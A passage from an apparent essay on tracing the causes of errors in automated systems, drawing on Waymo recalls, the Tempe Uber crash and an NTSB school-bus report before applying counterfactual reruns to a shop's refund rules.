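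All affected cars had the remedy by the end of June, but Waymo counted eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and another three on November 9, Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. No collisions or injuries were reported in these incidents, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), but Waymo was still working on a permanent fix.

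### How well people traced the errors

These cases support the traceability claim fairly well. In Tempe, investigators used the recorded labels and predicted paths to follow the error through the software to within tenths of a second. They needed access to Uber's data and a playback that Uber prepared at their request, and the final report came 20 months after the crash. Waymo traced its school-bus problem faster. The first known event was on September 22, 2025, its engineers identified the cause in October, and the fix began to reach cars on November 5.

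These cases probably make tracing look easier than it is, because a company that can't explain a failure has less to publish. The construction-zone filing may be more typical of difficult cases.

Tracing also worked when the false observation came from a person. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the NTSB's preliminary account, does not give a probable cause, but the false finding is easy to locate because the question and answer were recorded. The incident also shows that sending a doubtful case to a human doesn't guarantee a correct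 finding.

This happened two months after Waymo had finished updating its cars, and it was not the only incident. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the school-bus fix had been adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after the update. That is worrying, but the update may still have made incidents less frequent. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the update, while nearly a year passed between the update and the investigation. Even if the update had halved the monthly number of incidents, roughly three quarters of them would still have come after it. To judge the fix, we would need to know how many school buses the cars met in each period and separate the original fault from others, such as the assistant's wrong answer.

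A shop has an advantage over Waymo because it can easily rerun a refund decision. For each bad refund, it can correct the finding and rerun the old rule, then restore the original finding and run a corrected rule. The extractor was at fault if only the corrected finding gives the right result, and the rule was at fault if only the corrected rule does. If either change is enough, as was probably true of the school buses, the shop should fix both. If neither works on its own, the shop should try both together and check whether the form lacks a field. To do this, it needs the full record of inputs, prompts and answers that Handschuh and colleagues require, plus the version of the rule in force on the day of the decision.
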